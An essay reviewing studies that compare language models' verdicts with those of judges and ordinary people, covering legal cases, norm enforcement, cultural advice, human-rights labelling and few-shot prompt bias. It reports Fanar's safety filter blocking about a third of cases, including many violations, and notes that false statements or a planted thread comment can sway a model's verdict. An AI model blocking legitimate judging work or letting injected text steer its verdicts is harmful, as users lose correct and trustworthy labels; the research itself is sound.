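Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o judge more like a human. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited.

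### A car accident and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case more typical of an American judge's work than a war crimes appeal. A woman had been badly hurt in a car driven by a friend, and a court had valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Under Kansas law she could recover only $250,000 of this, while Nebraska law had no cap.

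The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Those sitting in Wyoming had a clear rule that told them to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Those sitting in South Dakota had a vaguer standard that told them to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both people lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and whether the woman or the driver was more sympathetic.

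Sympathy had no detectable effect this time, and the evidence that the law had an effect was weak at best. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that the judges reached the legally correct answer, as the experiment defined it, 52% of the time. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 eight versions of the complete file, 25 times each, and it reached that answer in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

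The judges' departures from the law tended to favour the injured woman. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although it was the correct choice for 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny her full compensation, whatever they thought of her character. The shortfall was larger under the vague standard (17 percentage points) than under the clear rule (8 points). When the standard led to the cap and the woman was the more sympathetic party, only 18% applied it.

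### Faithful to the law or missing part of the job

On one reading of these experiments, the model is the better judge because it applies the law and ignores legally irrelevant factors. On the other, judging includes recognising when a rule would produce an injustice, and a model that always applies the rule lacks that ability. Posner and Saran take the second reading seriously, citing the legal realists, who held that judges depart from formal rules for moral and policy reasons. They suggest that such departures may help the law develop and keep public support.

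The war crimes case gives more support to the first reading. If a judge goes easier on a repentant man but never says so, the prosecution can't answer the point and a higher court can't review it, so the leniency is hard to defend as an exercise of discretion. Posner and Saran mention a partial defence, that a judge might take remorse as evidence of what the man had intended at the time.

The second reading is more convincing for the accident case. A standard leaves room for judgement, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota law required the answer that counted as correct. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind as unconstitutional, so a judge's dislike of them isn't odd. The judges who avoided the cap under Wyoming's clear rule are harder to excuse.

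These results are a measured example of the earlier disagreement about whether a correct label is one that follows the rule or one that matches what the institution decides. A developer who wants to predict real judges would do badly with GPT-5's verdicts. Training on published opinions might not help much, since the judges' opinions in the first experiment didn't mention sympathy. Training on the outcomes could reproduce the effect of sympathy, but only as a statistical pattern, much as the program at St George's reproduced its selectors' preferences.

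Both readings of the comparison are also limited because the judges knew that nobody would go to prison or lose money. They were giving elicited verdicts, and their recorded decisions might be different.

A later study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compares sentencing by GPT, Gemini and Claude with that of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Less variation would be welcome if the differences among judges are arbitrary, but a model that always gave the same excessive sentence would also vary little. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which would hide any tendency the judges share.

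### Wrongness and punishment

Studies of everyday norms compare models with ordinary people instead of judges. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans about 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 in which somebody breaks a social norm: how others would react, and how they should. Possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and telling an authority. The researchers then put the same questions to six language models.

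People often expected nothing to happen, choosing "do nothing" in 22% of their answers about family and close friends, 38% about acquaintances and 60% about strangers. The models predicted far more punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. For acquaintances, the models with publicly available weights overestimated gossip by up to 66%. When asked what people should do, the models tended to switch from gossip to confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

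The models with public weights rated the acts themselves as more wrong than people did, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human ratings, and Claude 4.5 Opus rated the acts as significantly less wrong. So a model can agree with people that taking credit for a colleague's work is wrong and still misjudge what should happen as a result. This would matter for a forum if the label is a penalty, such as a ban, and not just a finding that someone broke a rule.

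The human answers are an imperfect standard. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others will enforce norms. If their participants did so, the models exaggerate punishment by more than the comparison shows.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found stricter verdicts from models than from people in a different task. They described situations in 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present, and asked models for advice. Two other models then judged whether the advice fitted the documented local custom. As a check, three people made 105 such judgements. They agreed with the two judging models 86% and 87% of the time, and accepted 96% of the answers that a judging model had accepted, so most disagreements were over answers that the models marked down and people did not. The check was small, and "stricter"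 here means requiring a closer match with a custom, not favouring harsher punishment.

### Human rights and the direction of error

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that language models are not always too strict, so requiring stronger grounds for finding a violation may not be enough to correct their verdicts. They wrote 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, collected answers from four chatbots and labelled each answer as respecting the relevant right, violating it or falling in between. They then asked four models to judge the answers, using a prompt that listed principles such as dignity and non-discrimination.

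| Judging model | Violations missed | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | Borderline answers called violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 10% | 11% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 9% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 7% | 47% |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | 74% | 1% | 9% |

Fanar missed most violations, while the other three models caught roughly 80% to 90%. Fanar's safety filter also blocked about a third of the cases, including a disproportionate share of the violations, so the table leaves out some of the cases it would fail to label. ChatGPT produced more false positives than missed violations, Grok did the reverse, and Gemini produced about as many of one as the other. On borderline answers, one model found a violation in most cases and another in fewer than a tenth, given the same prompt.

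Some of the "missed" violations may be honest disagreements. One question was whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. The researchers counted a plain "yes" as a breach of the right to equality, but plenty of people would give that answer. The same two people wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and when they checked 270 of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%.

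The errors in these studies have no common direction. Models overestimated punishment in one study, required too close a match with custom in another, and erred in both directions on human rights. In the legal experiments, the models' consistency disadvantaged the sympathetic defendant in one case and the injured woman in the other. A developer has to measure the direction of error for the particular model, rule and kind of case, and again after changing the model.

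Language models may also share a tendency to rely heavily on whatever the prompt contains. Arif and colleagues gave three models false statements about a country's customs, for example that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. When given only the country, the models gave advice that fitted the real custom 58% to 75% of the time. Adding the false statement cut this to between 16% and 43%. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy in two of the models by blocking the statement inside them, so those models already contained the correct information.

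A model that relies on the text it is given can seem faithful when that text is a valid precedent, but gullible when it is wrong. No study here tests whether the same mechanism explains both. Still, a forum that lets a model read the whole thread should consider that someone in the quarrel might write, "Everyone here knows that's just a joke," and that the comment could influence the model's verdict.

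### When the human standard is at fault

A low score against human labels can also mean that the labels are flawed. MoReBench, a test from 2025, has models analyse moral dilemmas and marks their answers against lists of points written by philosophers. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead asked the models to write the lists themselves. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human lists.

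Zhu and Lazar then checked the human lists against the benchmark's instructions, which say that a point should reflect what most good answers would include. By their count, 44% of the 11,450 points failed, often because they required a particular line of argument. Rewriting those points raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

The result is weaker evidence for the models than it appears. Language models decided which human points broke the instructions and wrote the replacements, and a more general requirement is usually easier to meet. The coverage test also doesn't separate models well. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered 86% of the human points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Points found only in the model-written lists outnumbered those found only in the human lists by more than two to one, but nearly half of these extra model points concerned practical advice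 and framing. Points about consequences and harm were about as common in one group as in the other.

The study does show that researchers can't assume the models are wrong when they disagree with experts without examining what the experts wrote. In this case the experts had broken a rule they were supposed to follow, and a researcher could check that they had. There may be no such rule when people disagree with a model about whether a post is threatening.

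### What is likely and what ought to be

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether models distinguish between predicting whom an employer will choose and judging whom the employer ought to choose. A model trained on text about discrimination in hiring could use that information to make the prediction, but shouldn't use it to make the judgement.

The benchmark has 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications, in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. One person in each pair belongs to a historically privileged group and the other to a marginalised one. The model answers two questions about the pair, who is likely to get the better outcome and who should. The score is

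separation = share of "should" questions on which the model treats both people alike − share of "likely" questions on which it does so.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people alike on 79% of the "should" questions, averaged over the six areas, and on about 24% of the "likely" ones, for a score of 0.55, the highest of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, mostly because it treated the two people alike on nearly all the "likely" questions as well. It rarely predicted discrimination even when the question asked for a prediction, which might reflect caution, so its low score isn't evidence of prejudice in its decisions.

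The score does not measure whether the predictions were accurate or whom the unequal answers favoured. It also depends on the prompt's wording. In hiring and housing, the "should" prompt included an instruction to select one candidate, so the model could treat both alike only by ignoring it. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing single words such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average by as much as 0.46.

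The benchmark calls its two questions descriptive and normative. Its descriptive question is what somebody will probably decide, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues asked whether a dog was large for their descriptive question. The benchmark's version is therefore closer to predicting a recorded decision. If a model answers the descriptive question in place of the normative one, an employer's past prejudice could end up in a label meant to show who deserves the job.

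When the researchers reversed the order of the two people in the prompt, they found that all six models favoured whoever came first if they had to choose. Sonnet's unequal "should" answers had seemed to favour the privileged person strongly, but that person had always come first. After averaging over both orders, the researchers found that the models' hiring choices leaned towards the marginalised candidate. Anyone who asks a model to pick between two applicants should therefore ask twice, with the order swapped.

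### Examples that shift the verdict

Developers often add a few worked examples to a prompt to show a model how to apply a rule. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of "yes" and "no" in these examples affects the model's later verdicts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. Two people labelled the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

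When one or two of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of people's. When three were acceptances, its rate rose to 86% on one dataset, where people accepted 56.5%, and to 83% on the other, where people accepted 63.5%. Three rejections didn't produce a comparable fall. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's existing lean towards acceptance, which extra acceptances strengthened and extra rejections only offset.

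Only one set of examples was skewed towards acceptance, and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Judging whether an answer about a video is right is also simpler than judging whether a post is a threat. Still, the study suggests how recorded decisions could influence labels that were meant to replace them. A developer who copies four examples from a moderation log will probably also copy the log's balance of removals.

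Balancing the examples may not be enough, because each example shows the model where the boundary between acceptable answers and violations lies, as well as how often to accept an answer. Raad and colleagues added two acceptable answers and two violations to their prompt, and Fanar then caught 45% of violations, up from 26%. On borderline answers, three of the four models moved towards the middle and Grok became more lenient.

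### The people behind a model's verdict

A model that labels posts learned to judge from people, even though no moderator with a quota or a grudge takes part in the labelling. Its training text includes court opinions, forum arguments and news reports, which contain many of the recorded decisions and casual verdicts whose faults the developer wanted to avoid. Companies then usually adjust the model with another set of human labels, collected by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and this training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Delphi's builders could list the judgements they trained it on, but nobody could do this for a general-purpose model.

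Arif and colleagues' work gives direct evidence that language models' advice favours the customs of English-speaking countries, but doesn't show where this slant came from. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22–26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7–9 points. A forum in Jakarta that gave a model its rules but not its location could therefore get verdicts better suited to the United States.

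Rai and colleagues suggest that the models' tendency to favour punishment comes from training text that contains more outrage than everyday restraint, from feedback that rewards decisive answers, or from safety policies that encourage condemnation. They tested only finished models, so they can't tell which of these, if any, is responsible. The cause matters for the remedy, because a company could change how it collects feedback much more easily than it could replace most of its training text.

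Developers usually defend model-written labels by reporting how often they match human ones. This helps catch a model that has misunderstood the task, but mistakes shared by the model and the people, such as misreading the same dialect, also raise agreement. Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because they learn from much of the same text. Arif and colleagues' two judging models agreed with each other on 94% of all answers, more often than either agreed with people in the small check.

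High agreement with human judges can even count against a model. A model that matched every judge in the accident case would have departed from the law, as the experiment defined it, almost half the time. Whether that would make it a bad judge depends on how much discretion judges should have, which agreement scores don't measure.

Some faults in a model's verdicts can be found without agreeing on the right answer. Swapping the order of two equally qualified candidates should not change who deserves the job, so a model that changes its choice is making a mistake, whichever candidate one prefers. Collier used the same kind of test at St George's when he changed an applicant's sex and race on the screen. Passing such a test does not show that a model's verdict is right. GPT-5 gave the same answer however sympathetic the injured woman was, but people can still reasonably disagree about whether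 she should have got the other $500,000.
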